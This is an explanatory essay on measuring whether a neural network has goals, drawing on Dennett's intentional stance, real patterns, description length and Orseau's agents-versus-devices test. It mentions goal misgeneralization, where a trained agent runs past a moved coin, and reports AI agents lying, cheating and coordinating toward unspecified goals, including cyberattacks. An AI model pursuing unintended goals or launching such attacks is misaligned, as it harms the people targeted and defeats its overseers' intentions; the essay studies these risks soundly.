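# Having no goals as the predictive uselessness of the intentional stance toward a neural network

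## What does it mean to say that a network has no goals?

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns inputs, such as a sentence or the pixels of an image, into outputs, such as a probability for each possible next word. The outputs depend on the network's weights, which are adjustable numbers; a large language model has billions of them. Engineers pick a score, such as how much probability the network gave to the word that came next, and a training program changes the weights a little at a time to improve the score. After training, the engineers can look up every number in the network and still not see from them why it produces its outputs. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, call the weights "unfathomable to the engineer".

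Some researchers want to be able to say that a neural network has no goals. They worry that a capable system pursuing an outcome nobody intended could do great harm along the way, and a system that pursues nothing would not pose that danger. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose building a system called Scientist AI that would predict events without pursuing anything. An earlier paper on Scientist AI, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), also claims that some existing networks have no goals. It counts a chess program as goal-directed because the program prefers winning to losing, but denies that a language model is goal-directed if its training has only fitted it to the distribution of human text.

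The philosopher Daniel Dennett treated talk of beliefs and desires as a method of prediction, and held that a system has beliefs and desires when the method works on it. If he is right, saying that a network has no goals means that the method does not work on the network.

### Three ways to predict a chess program

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, asked how someone playing against a chess computer might predict its next move. The player could take what Dennett called the physical stance, starting from the machine's physical state and using the laws of physics to trace the effects of a keystroke through the circuits until the machine prints its reply. Dennett thought this would work in principle but was hopeless in practice for a chess computer. However, the player must take the physical stance to foresee a breakdown, such as the machine failing to move because it isn't plugged in.

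A player who knows the program can take the design stance, which means ignoring the electricity and following the instructions step by step, assuming that the machine works as designed. The player can do this at different levels of detail, thinking in terms of transistors, multipliers, or large components that generate strategies and test their consequences. Most people take the design stance toward an alarm clock and predict when it will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

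By 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex for their designers to predict in either way. An opponent could still work out the best move, given the rules and the aim of winning, and expect the program to make it. This is taking the intentional stance, which means predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs (here, about where the pieces stand) and desires (here, for checkmate). The opponent has to assume that the program runs as designed, as in the design stance, and also that the design is good, so a blind spot in the program will make the prediction fail.

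Dennett did not think the player had to decide whether the machine really has beliefs. The player can call them beliefs, "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots", and will do the same calculation and expect the same move. The same person can also switch stances, treating the machine as an agent during the match and as a circuit when it needs repair.

### From a situation to a prediction

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, set out the steps of the intentional stance more fully. The predictor first decides to treat the system as a rational agent, then works out what that agent ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose. Dennett's working rule is to credit the agent with every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience. The predictor then works out what the agent ought to want. For people, this starts with survival, food, comfort and the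 absence of pain, and extends to whatever they believe to be a means to those ends. Finally, the predictor expects the agent to do what would further its desires if its beliefs were true. The predictor starts by assuming perfect rationality and lowers the estimate when the system falls short.

The intentional stance seldom predicts a single act. Dennett points out that in a typical chess position, a player has a great many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen reasonable ones. Someone who takes the intentional stance may have no idea which of those the player will choose, but can still rule out most of the legal moves.

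Attributing desires is the awkward step with a neural network. An observer knows an animal's desires in advance from biology, and can use them to infer its beliefs from its behaviour. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that there is no such starting point for a language model, because its goals and its beliefs are both uncertain. Proposing that the model wants to reduce its training loss, the error score that training drove down, is rather like proposing that every animal wants to maximise its genetic fitness. That description fits what shaped the animal but poorly predicts what a hungry animal will do this afternoon.

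### The lectern and the thermostat

If the intentional stance consists of choosing beliefs and desires that fit a thing's behaviour, it seems to apply to everything. Dennett raised this objection to his own view, using the lectern he was speaking from as an example. Suppose the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, so the stance predicts the lectern's behaviour correctly every time.

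Dennett replied that we get "no predictive power" from the lectern story "that we did not antecedently have". Everybody in the room already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and Dennett had picked its beliefs and desires to match. By contrast, when a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, an observer who knows nothing about this mouse, or about the wiring of any mouse, can predict which way it will go, and the prediction could be wrong.

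A *goal attribution* is a hypothesis that a system's outputs are chosen to bring about some stated outcome. People can always invent one that fits a network's past outputs, as Dennett did for the lectern, so a good fit does not show that the network has goals. The attribution must also improve predictions. A *mechanistic description* is any account of how inputs become outputs that mentions no goals, such as the weights, a circuit diagram or a table of rules. The **no-goals claim** is that no goal attribution improves prediction of the network beyond what a mechanistic description allows. A single goal attribution that did so would refute the claim.

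It is harder to say whether a thermostat has goals. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett describes how the intentional stance would explain a thermostat's switch closing at noon. The thermostat had noticed that the room was colder than 65 degrees, wanted it to be 65, and took closing the switch to be the means of getting there. Someone who has never looked inside the box can use this explanation to predict that the heating will come on if they open a window in January. An engineer who understands the switch can make the same prediction from the mechanism, and adding a desire for 65 degrees doesn't improve it.

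Dennett counted the thermostat among systems with beliefs and desires, but called it about as "degenerate" a case as could hold anyone's attention. This is partly because so little ties the device to heat. The same control mechanism, connected to other equipment, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. If engineers enabled it to detect shivering occupants, buy fuel from the cheapest dealer and check the weather stripping, each addition would make it harder to interpret the device as anything other than a system for keeping a room warm. Dennett saw no point in this series of additions at which real beliefs suddenly appear.

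Bennett looks for the difference between an animal and a simple thermostat in the range of behaviour that a goal can unify. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells, and he doubts that a physiological account would find anything that those behaviours share and the animal's other behaviours lack. Grouping them as attempts to get food lets us make predictions that we couldn't make otherwise. In the thermostat, one switch already accounts for every case that the supposed desire covers.

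### Two claims that sound the same

Finding no stored objective in a network's weights does not show that the network has no goals. For example, a programmer once told Dennett what was wrong with a rival's chess program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful, since an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet nothing stored in the program amounted to an instruction to bring out the queen.

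Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, imagines how a chess program could bring its queen out too early without being instructed to. Suppose the program considers its least valuable pieces first, turns to the queen only if no other piece has an acceptable move, and scores moves by a standard of aggression that suits the middle of a game. Few opening moves are aggressive enough to score well, so the program keeps turning to the queen too soon. Cummins thinks it wrong to say that such a program *believes* it should deploy its queen. In his view, a belief has to be available to the system as a premise for reasoning, and this program merely follows its rules, much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it. On Dennett's test, the missing instruction doesn't matter, because an opponent can use the attribution to predict the program's moves with or without it.

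The anecdote is weaker evidence for a goal than it looks. "This program tends to move its queen early" mentions no goal, and it would help the opponent nearly as much as the goal attribution does. To show that the goal attribution adds something, the programmer would need a case where the two descriptions lead to different predictions. One test is whether the program would go to some trouble to clear another way out for the queen if a player blocked the usual one.

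People also confuse the claim that a network has no goals with the claim that nobody designed it to have goals. Training can produce goals that no designer chose. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin, and rewarded it only when it did so. The coin always lay at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end of the level. An observer could have predicted this by assuming that the agent was trying to reach the end, but not by relying on the designers' intentions. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues use the term "implicit agency" for goal-directed behaviour that designers never specified. Bengio's September 2026 post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes recent incidents in which AI agents coordinated toward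 goals nobody had specified, including launching cyberattacks.

### Putting numbers on it

Saying how much a goal attribution helps requires a few terms from statistics and decision theory, and a simple example illustrates most of them. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), which builds on Dennett's idea, describes a mouse in the middle of a small grid, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or right. The mouse can see the cheese and moves toward it 80 percent of the time.

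A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each output for each input. The mouse's policy is to move toward the cheese with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2. A *utility function* scores outcomes by how strongly a supposed agent prefers them, for example +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

*Prediction error* measures how badly a forecaster's probabilities match what happens. It is the average, over many moves, of the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the move that occurred. Natural logarithms give the error in nats and base-2 logarithms give it in bits (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A forecaster who gives left and right even odds has an error of 0.69 nats, or 1 bit. One who supposes that the mouse wants the cheese, gives the move toward it a probability of 80 percent, and is right 80 percent of the time has an error of 0.50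 nats, or 0.72 bits. In chess, a player who can narrow the reply from thirty equally likely legal moves to six reduces the error from 4.9 bits to 2.6.

*Description length* is the number of bits needed to state something in a fixed language. If the cheese could be in any of 1,000 places, a table with one left-or-right entry for each place would take 1,000 bits. The words "go towards the cheese" take 168 bits at eight bits a character, however many places there are. Dennett later based his account of real patterns on savings of this kind. Shorter descriptions also matter to a forecaster with little data. In the Bayesian scheme that *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* adopts, the shorter of two theories that fit the evidence equally well counts as exponentially more probable.

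With these terms the no-goals claim becomes a statement about a difference. Let B be the *baseline*, the goal-free description that the predictor already uses, and let G be a goal attribution. Then:

*predictive gain of G = (prediction error using B) − (prediction error using B and G together)*

A predictor can ignore a G that doesn't help, so the best available gain is never below zero. Saying that a network has no goals means that this gain is exactly zero.

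This still leaves four things unstated: which predictor, which baseline, which inputs and which target variables.

The *predictor* is the person or system that forecasts the network's outputs, with limited knowledge, memory and computing time. A predictor who can run the network's weights on any input gets the exact output probabilities, and attributing goals to the network cannot improve on those. A predictor who can only use the network through a chat window is in the same position as the householder with the thermostat. Dennett imagined Martians who could predict human behavior from physics alone, and he denied that this would mean humans have no beliefs.

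Changing the baseline can reverse the verdict even when the predictor stays the same. The forecaster who credited the mouse with a desire for cheese did 0.19 nats better than even odds. Suppose a rival forecaster uses a two-line table to predict that the mouse will go left 80 percent of the time when the cheese is on the left, and right 80 percent of the time when it is on the right. The rival's error is also 0.50 nats, and adding the desire to the table gains nothing. It is also hard to decide what may go into a baseline. Dennett held that the design stance relies on the notion of function, which is itself relative to a purpose. A researcher who labels part of a network "the component that searches for a way out" may therefore already have put a goal into a description that was meant to be free of goals.

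The *input distribution* is how often each kind of input occurs in the set used to score the predictions. If the coin is always at the end of the level, "it wants the coin" and "it wants to reach the end" give the same predictions, and only levels with the coin elsewhere can distinguish them. Inputs can also create the appearance of a goal. In another of Cummins's versions of the chess story, the queen comes out early because good opponents draw it out, and he concludes that the goal belongs to the opponents.

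*Target variables* are the features of the world that a supposed goal is about. MacDermott and colleagues have to name one before they can measure anything, and in their mouse example the variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard object that even this is vague, since the mouse might be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. A result of zero depends just as much on the choice of variable. Suppose a mouse ignores cheese and always heads for the warmer side of the grid, and the cheese is placed without regard to warmth. Testing for cheese will show no predictive gain over even odds, but testing for warmth will show the largest gain possible.

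## When is a pattern in behaviour real, and when is there none?

A mouse that always heads for the warm side of a grid behaves regularly, even if an observer who tests only for cheese sees no pattern in its movements. Dennett's account of goals needs a criterion for when such a regularity exists, whether or not anyone has noticed it, and when there is none. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) offers one.

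Philosophers usually assumed that beliefs either exist or don't, and Dennett wanted a milder position. He compared beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point that no one will find by taking an object apart. The Earth pulls on every part of the Moon, not on one point inside it, but the point is useful for calculating how the Moon will move. Two critics objected to the comparison for opposite reasons. Peter Smith thought centres of gravity were useful fictions, and Fred Dretske thought they were real.

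Dennett was not much interested in whether abstract points exist, because anyone can define as many as they like. He defined "Dennett's lost sock center" as the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he had ever lost. This point is as well defined as a centre of gravity, but it has no use. Dennett wanted to count useful abstractions as real, and he thought that beliefs and desires were among them. On this view, a network's goal could be real even if engineers could never find it among the weights, provided that attributing the goal to the network helps to predict its behaviour.

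### Six frames of dots

Dennett used a simpler kind of pattern to separate useful abstractions from useless ones. He had a computer print six frames, A to F, each with ten rows of ninety dots. In each row, the program alternated ten black dots with ten white ones, making a line of five black squares that Dennett called "bar code". It also added noise, from almost none in frame D, through 25 percent in A and C, to so much in F that nobody could see the squares.

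Dennett thought that an "indiscernible pattern" was close to a contradiction, because a pattern has to be something that an observer could in principle pick out. On this view, the fact that the same program made all six frames doesn't show that bar code is present but hidden in F. To make the idea exact, Dennett used the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, on which a series is random if no description of it is appreciably shorter than the series itself. Any frame can be described by a *bit map*, which gives the colour of each dot in turn and takes 900 bits. Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, contrast a record of a million tosses of a fair coin, which has no real shortcut, with a million digits that can be replaced by "print '01' half a million times".

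Dennett counts a pattern in some data as real if the data has a description shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". The sender can describe frame D by stating the bar-code rule and listing the few dots that break it. Sending just the letter "D" would be shorter still, but it doesn't count, because a code has to work for every possible frame, and giving each one its own name would take names 900 bits long.

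The saving shrinks quickly as noise increases. Suppose that 25 percent noise gives a quarter of the dots the wrong colour. Identifying one dot out of 900 takes about ten bits, so a list of 225 wrong dots would take 2,250 bits, far more than the 900 bits of the bit map. A better code uses the fact that right dots are three times as common as wrong ones, and describes the whole frame in about 730 bits plus the rule. With 1 percent noise, the corrections take only about 73 bits. With 50 percent noise, they take all 900, and the rule makes the message longer than the bit map. Geometry Matters' *Are patterns real or imagined?* reproduces a similar demonstration by the philosopher Tyler Millhouse, who added more and more noise to a checkerboard image. His six images each took up 65 KB uncompressed, and 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 KB after compression.

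Frame F is the example of a frame with no pattern in Dennett's paper, but it is an imperfect one because its noise came from a computer's random number generator. Dennett notes that such a generator isn't really random. It is a short program that will print the same digits again if someone starts it in the same way. For a large enough frame of this kind, a description of the generator and the bar-code program would be much shorter than the bit map. By Dennett's own test the frame would then contain a real pattern, although nobody looking at the dots would guess it. Describing frame F as bar code saves nothing, but the claim that no description would save anything is much stronger, and for long strings it is generally impossible to prove.

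People can also miss a pattern because of how they look at the data. Dennett imagined rewriting frame B in hexadecimal, with one symbol for every four dots. The groups of four don't line up with the runs of ten, so the result looks random to a human reader, even though it still has a short description. Chess experts can remember a position from a real game at a glance but do much worse when the same pieces are scattered at random, while novices find both boards equally hard. So an observer who sees no goal in a network's outputs has learned little about whether a goal would shorten the description.

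### Accuracy and brevity

Someone can describe frame A as a bar code and list every exception, call it a "bar code with 25 percent noise", or just call it a "bar code". Each description is shorter than the one before and leaves out more. Dennett imagines two people betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple rule and accepts that he will often be wrong. Brown finds some order in what Jones treats as noise and is wrong only 5 percent of the time, but his calculations are laborious. Both do better than chance, and Jones may get richer than Brown because he can place more bets. Dennett thought that scientists constantly make Jones's choice, as when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's for everyday engineering.

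Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, measures the total length of a description as the number of bits needed to state the rule plus the number needed to correct its mistakes. For the string 0110111001101110, he counts one bit for each mistake and ignores the length of the words "repeat *n* times". Repeating "01" eight times takes 2 bits and makes 10 mistakes, for a total of 12 bits. Repeating "01101111" twice takes 8 bits and makes 2 mistakes, for a total of 10 bits. Writing out the string takes 16 bits.

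Repeating "01101111" is therefore the best of Gładziejewski's three candidates, but writing "01101110" twice is better still, because it reproduces the string exactly and takes only 8 bits. If people can miss a better rule for sixteen digits, they can certainly miss one for a neural network. So even if a goal attribution beats every goal-free rule anyone has tried, it might lose to one nobody has thought of, and vice versa.

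### A chess player made of cells

Dennett used the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Horton Conway, as a simple starting point for an argument about minds. It runs on a grid of square cells, each either on or off. At each time step, a cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, it will be on. Otherwise it will be off. These rules are the whole physics of the Life world, and anyone patient enough can use them to predict the future of any configuration without error.

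In Conway's Game of Life, three live cells in a row become a column at the next tick, then a row again, and keep alternating. A *glider* is a group of five live cells that returns to its original shape after four ticks, one step further along a diagonal. An *eater* can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair itself. No cell ever moves, but thinking in terms of moving gliders saves a lot of calculation. Someone who sees a glider in an empty region can predict that it will have moved a hundred steps after 400 ticks, without calculating any cells. The prediction could fail if stray debris hits the glider and breaks it.

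People can use gliders and eaters to build a universal Turing machine, which can run any computer program. William Poundstone calculated that a self-reproducing configuration containing such a machine would need about ten trillion cells. If each cell were a millimetre wide, the screen would be about three kilometres across, and anyone far enough away to see all of it would see only a glow. Suppose such a machine is playing chess against itself. Dennett points out that someone who guesses this and works out which groups of cells stand for which moves can predict what the configuration will do by looking for a good move.

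| What the predictor tracks | Work needed to predict a move | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | Trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks | Nothing |
| Gliders and eaters | The paths and collisions of a vast number of shapes | Debris breaks a shape |
| Symbols and machine states | Every step of the chess program | Debris breaks the machine |
| Chess positions and the aim of winning | Finding the best move | Debris breaks the machine, or the program plays badly |

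Dennett stresses that prediction takes enormously less calculation in the bottom row than in the top one. But much of that reduction comes from tracking symbols and machine states instead of trillions of cells. A predictor can do this by following the program's instructions, without supposing that the program wants to win. Comparing the bottom row with the row above it would show what the goal contributes.

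The Life world is also unusually neat. Ladyman, in *Patterns All The Way Up*, points out that the cells determine everything in it and are the only place to look for a glider. Scientists usually expect a real object to show up in several independent kinds of measurement. The patterns they find are also mostly approximate. The gas laws, for example, describe a system of some 10<sup>23</sup> degrees of freedom with just three, and nobody could recover the position of each molecule from them. Engineers can read every weight in a neural network, so in that respect it is more like the Life world than like a gas. But predictions about its goals are more like the gas laws, because they rarely determine the exact output.

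### Regular behaviour without goals

A network that printed "01" forever would be about as far from frame F as possible, but nobody would have reason to say it wanted anything. Having no goals is therefore different from having no pattern. An observer can show that there is a pattern by finding a description more efficient than the bit map, but showing that goals help requires a description with goals that is more efficient than the best one without them.

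Let *L*<sub>0</sub> be the length of the bit map of a network's outputs. Let *L*<sub>F</sub> be the total length of the shortest description that mentions no goal, and *L*<sub>G</sub> the total length of the shortest one that uses a goal, in both cases with the bits for correcting mistakes. Then:

*there is a pattern if L<sub>F</sub> or L<sub>G</sub> is less than L<sub>0</sub>*

*a goal shortens the description if L<sub>G</sub> is less than L<sub>F</sub>*

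With an ideal code, the number of bits needed to correct mistakes equals the forecaster's prediction error summed over all outputs. These totals also include the length of the rule, which predictive gain leaves out.

When the mouse's cheese can be in any of a thousand places, "go towards the cheese" is much shorter than the table, so the mouse's behaviour has a real pattern. But if the cheese is the only yellow thing on the grid, "go towards the yellow" is just as short, and it may mean only that a patch of colour makes the mouse turn. So far, the goal has been shown to be a better description than the table, but not a better one than this response to colour.

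### Bennett's unity condition

Bennett's *unity condition* allows talk of goals only when a goal unites episodes of behaviour that otherwise have nothing relevant in common. He imagines a water creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One kind of stimulus always leads to one kind of movement, so saying that the creature wants food adds nothing, even if the movement usually gets it fed.

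Bennett thinks a goal explains an animal's behaviour only if both the situations and the movements are too varied for a description of this kind. The best single description of the situations should be that the animal can do something in each to get food, and the best single description of the movements should be that they tend to get it food. He then loosens this to allow for mistakes. An animal that snaps at a fly-sized piece of bark is in a situation that resembles one in which it could eat, and it does what would have worked there. If the animal also catches flies in other ways but passes up every other chance to eat bark, that is evidence that it was trying to catch a fly and made a mistake.

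A thermostat with only one switch fails this test, though Dennett's more elaborate version would come closer to passing. An animal might have run, swum, climbed and killed to get food, guided by various sights, sounds and smells. Suppose it can now reach food only by digging, which no observer has seen it do. A list of its past responses gives no prediction here, because it doesn't include digging. An observer who thinks the animal is after food will expect it to dig, a prediction that might be wrong but that the list couldn't supply.

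Bennett saw that this prediction needs some backing, because the animal's past ways of getting food might be unrelated to each other and so no guide to a new one. He gives two reasons why they might be a guide. Evolution may have kept a whole set of mechanisms because they got the animal's ancestors fed, or the animal may be able to learn which movements bring food. Training could play a similar part for a network, since it keeps the weight changes that improve the score. It would still leave open which goal to attribute, since the agent that ran past its coin had been rewarded in training for reaching it.

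A chess program may choose all its moves with the same search procedure, so in one sense they share a mechanism. If that were enough to fail the condition, then finding a planning procedure inside a network would count as evidence against its having goals, which seems backwards. Bennett's examples suggest a narrower reading, on which a system fails when its behaviour comes from a fixed link between one kind of stimulus and one kind of movement. The chess program has no such link. Its good moves have no shape in common on the board, and an opponent can group them only by how they help it to win.

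### Whether good predictions are enough

Millhouse doubts the basic step in Dennett's argument, which infers a real pattern from a simple model that predicts well. In *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2021), he argues that the practice of data scientists complicates Dennett's picture of high-level models as compressed records of fine-grained behaviour. A model could predict well without being such a record. "The rook will take the queen" may be an excellent prediction about the Life configuration, but nobody could use it to restore the ten trillion cells, as they could restore a photograph from a compressed file.

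Two computer programs can sort every list into the same order by different steps. A short model of the inputs and outputs will predict both programs equally well, so we can't infer from its success which steps either one takes. In the same way, a goal attribution might predict a network's outputs very well while giving a false picture of what happens inside it.

In "Really Real Patterns" (2021), Millhouse therefore asks how much work it takes to interpret the physical system as having the pattern. According to the Santa Fe Institute's summary, the more complex the interpretation has to be, the less real the pattern is likely to be. Geometry Matters explains that an interpretation is simpler when the physical states that count as one state of the model resemble each other and differ from those that count as another. If a short rule turns the streams of gliders in the chess player made of cells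 into chess moves, the observer has probably found a chess player. An observer who needs a separate dictionary entry for every configuration could find a chess game in almost anything, because the observer is choosing the moves when writing the dictionary.

Dennett can reply that he never took a goal attribution to describe inner steps. He treated statements about beliefs as indirect measurements of dispositions spread across the brain and body. He wrote that a system can follow a sensible rule of thought without containing a statement of it, just as a bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics. Someone who wants to know which sorting program is running can add timings or internal states to the data and repeat the test. Andersen (2024), in *Pattern Ontologies At Work*, defends patterns on related, pragmatist grounds. She thinks critics who invent perverse examples that meet the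 definition of a pattern misunderstand its purpose, because a bare definition shouldn't rule particular examples in or out.

This reply works well if "has goals" only describes behaviour, but it helps less with worries about what the network will do next year. Two networks can behave the same way on every input anyone has tried and differently on a new one, and in that case their inner steps matter a lot.

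### When one pattern makes another unnecessary

James Ladyman and Don Ross gave a stricter version of Dennett's test in their 2007 book *Every Thing Must Go*. For them, a real pattern must be *projectible*, meaning it supports predictions about unobserved cases. It must also carry information about some data more economically than the bit map. A pattern fails the test if a more economical real pattern makes it unnecessary. Ladyman and Ross measured economy by *logical depth*, the number of steps a computer needs to produce a string from its shortest program. Suñé and Martínez restate the definition using the length of the shortest program instead.

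Suñé and Martínez then show that the definition admits patterns padded with junk. Their example data is a random 600-megabyte string written out twice. The first 200 megabytes of the string are a real pattern, because they appear twice. But if another 200 megabytes of random digits are added to the end of them, the result still meets the definition, because it carries information about the data and nothing shorter reproduces the data in full. To fix this, they call a pattern Q *dispensable* if there is a simpler pattern P such that adding Q to P does not further shorten the description of the data. The padded pattern is dispensable, because the same pattern without the junk shortens the description just as much.

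A goal attribution is dispensable if it adds no predictive power to a goal-free description that is also simpler. The claim that a network has no goals is very close to this, but it doesn't require the goal-free description to be simpler. For a predictor who can run a network's weights, a goal attribution adds nothing, but the weights are far longer than the attribution, so they don't make it dispensable. A researcher who says that a network has no goals because its weights already predict everything is therefore using a much easier test than one who has found a goal-free rule as short as the goal attribution.

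McAllister (2026), in *Is any pattern nonreal?*, rejects the attempt to sort real patterns from unreal ones. Any set of data is the sum of any pattern you like and whatever is left over. Oceanographers, for example, divide up measurements of sea level in several ways. One pattern is an ellipsoid, about twenty kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles, which they attribute to the Earth's rotation. Another is a difference of about 150 metres between the seas around Iceland and around Sri Lanka, which they attribute to uneven gravity. Each pattern leaves a different remainder, and none of the patterns is the only correct one.

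McAllister argues that we can't identify real patterns by how short a description of the data they give, because that depends on the noise. Suppose a physical cause produces the pattern that gives the shortest description of some data. An experimenter could leave that cause alone and change everything else that affects the measurements until an unrelated pattern gave a shorter description. The original pattern would then no longer count as real, even though its cause was the same. McAllister concludes that every pattern in the data is evidence of something in the world.

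If McAllister is right, we learn little by calling a network's goal a real pattern, since even the lectern's desire to stay where it is would be one. But the no-goals claim doesn't depend on whether the pattern is real. It is about how well people predict the network's behaviour with and without attributing a goal to it, and McAllister accepts that some patterns fit new data with less noise than others. Someone who expects the chess player made of cells to avoid losing its queen will still predict its moves better than someone who has picked a pattern at random.

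## How can the predictive gain from attributing a goal be measured?

Dennett never wrote down a formula for predictive gain, but his criterion suggests measuring it as the prediction error with a mechanistic description alone, minus the error with that description and the best goal attribution together. The same predictor must make both forecasts for the same inputs, or the difference could come from a better predictor or easier inputs. The best goal attribution is the one that lowers the error most among those the researcher considers. The claim that a network has no goals implies that the gain is zero, but testing a limited number of outputs can only show that it is close to zero.

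Rajcic and Søgaard point out that several intentional interpretations of one system can be equally valid if each predicts well. This is a problem for identifying a network's goal but not for testing the no-goals claim, which is false if any interpretation improves prediction.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) leaves a precise definition of an AI system's goals to future work. In the meantime, it proposes measuring a system's *time horizon*, the difficulty of the hardest tasks at which it succeeds about half the time. A long time horizon shows that a system is capable, but does not show that predicting its behavior requires attributing goals to it. Two earlier proposals come closer to measuring predictive gain, one by comparing goals with rules and the other by comparing goals with chance.

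### Weighing goals against rules

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) imagine an observer who watches a system receive inputs and produce outputs. The observer asks how probable those outputs would be if the system were a *device*, and if it were an *agent*. A device is a rule that gives the probability of the next output based on the inputs and outputs so far. An agent has a utility function and a planner that works out which actions best serve that function.

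The observer doesn't know which device or which agent it might be, and so averages over many of each. Every device *d* gets a weight *w<sub>d</sub>*, and every utility function *u* gets a weight *w<sub>u</sub>*, with each set of weights adding up to one:

*M<sub>device</sub> = sum over d of w<sub>d</sub> × P(outputs | inputs, d)*

*M<sub>agent</sub> = sum over u of w<sub>u</sub> × P(outputs | inputs, u)*

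The agents don't have to be perfect. Each takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and the observer averages over all values of ε. If the observer starts by thinking that a device and an agent are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

*P(agent | outputs, inputs) = M<sub>agent</sub> / (M<sub>agent</sub> + M<sub>device</sub>)*

If there are only a few candidates, the observer can weight them equally. For the general case, Orseau and colleagues suggest a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, where ℓ is the description length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a goal that takes ten more bits to state than a rule must make the outputs about a thousand times more probable than the rule does before the two explanations are equally probable.

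They illustrate the idea with three examples of the kinds Dennett uses. Someone who supposes that a falling stone wants to reach the ground must still explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's physics predicts directly. A thermostat is on the "knife edge" because the mechanistic description, "if temperature is below the command, start heating", is about as simple as the goal-based one, "make sure the temperature is close to the command". The third example is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's go-playing program. This network plays at a high level even without searching through possible continuations. A mechanistic description of it would be mostly a long list of weights, while "it wants to win at the game of go" takes one line.

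The line about go is short because it leaves the hard part, finding good moves, to the planner. A forecaster must be able to find good moves in go to use the line to predict even one move.

### Six paths through a grid

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a small grid with walls and four balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta. The experimenter moved a triangle along a path, and a program calculated whether a device or an agent better explained the path. The devices chose each move based on the previous move and the contents of the cell straight ahead. This gives 24 possible situations and 4<sup>24</sup>, or about 280 trillion, possible rule tables. The agents had only four possible goals, one for each balloon.

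The first two columns of figures below show the total prediction error for each path, in nats. The last column is a further calculation from those figures. An observer who gives rules and goals half the weight each is using both together, as the reconstruction requires. Subtracting that observer's error from the error with rules alone gives:

*predictive gain = −ln(2 × P(device | outputs, inputs))*

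| Path of the triangle | Error with rules | Error with goals | Gain from adding goals to rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | −0.69 |
| Turning whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | −0.69 |
| Moving at random | 141.64 | 144.11 | −0.61 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 6.16 |
| Roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | 10.80 |
| Changing from one balloon to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | 33.49 |

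The gain can fall slightly below zero because this observer doesn't know in advance whether to ignore the goals. Giving them half the weight can lower the gain to at most 0.69 nats, or one bit, below zero over the whole path. So attributing goals doesn't improve prediction for the first three paths.

A goal can help predict a system's behavior even when the system pursues it badly. The triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, but its path was still easier to predict from that goal than from the rules.

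The result can depend heavily on which goals are considered, as the path with a change of balloon shows. Orseau and colleagues allowed the agent to change its goal partway, with a probability of 1/(*t* + 1) at step *t*. Without this possibility, the error with goals was 92.14 nats, well above the 64.49 for rules. A researcher who had considered only fixed goals would have concluded that the triangle had no goals.

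The four goals also left out avoiding walls, which seems a natural goal to attribute to the wall-following triangle. Adding it would barely improve predictions, because the simple rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" already predicts the triangle's path very well.

For the random path, the method gave a probability of 92 percent that the triangle was a device. That figure only compares the rules with the goals, and both predicted the path poorly. A forecaster who gave all four directions equal probability would have had an error of 138.6 nats over the 100 moves, lower than the error of either.

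The gains may also be overstated. The agents' planner used the triangle's position and a map of the grid, while the rules used only the last move and the next cell, so some of the advantage may come from the map rather than from attributing a goal. A fairer test would let the rules use the map too.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which includes the experiment with the coin at the end of the level, uses the same method to distinguish systems that keep their abilities in a new setting but pursue the wrong thing from systems that lose their abilities. The researchers constructed paths on a 20-by-20 grid to imitate each case. When a path led efficiently to the target's old location, the error was 14.1 nats for predictions based on goals and 30 for predictions based on rules, so the path still looked like an agent's. When a path wandered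 at random until it crossed a memorised route, the errors were 72 and 69, and the probability that the path came from an agent was about 7 percent.

These paths were artificial and did not come from the network that ran past the coin. Langosco and colleagues warn that sensible weights for goals are hard to choose and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raise two objections to Orseau's method in *Discovering Agents*. If a system makes only one two-way choice, the description of its behaviour is already so short that attributing a goal could not shorten it. The method also considers only what a system actually does, so it might attribute a goal to a system that has an effect only by accident. Their example is a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe.

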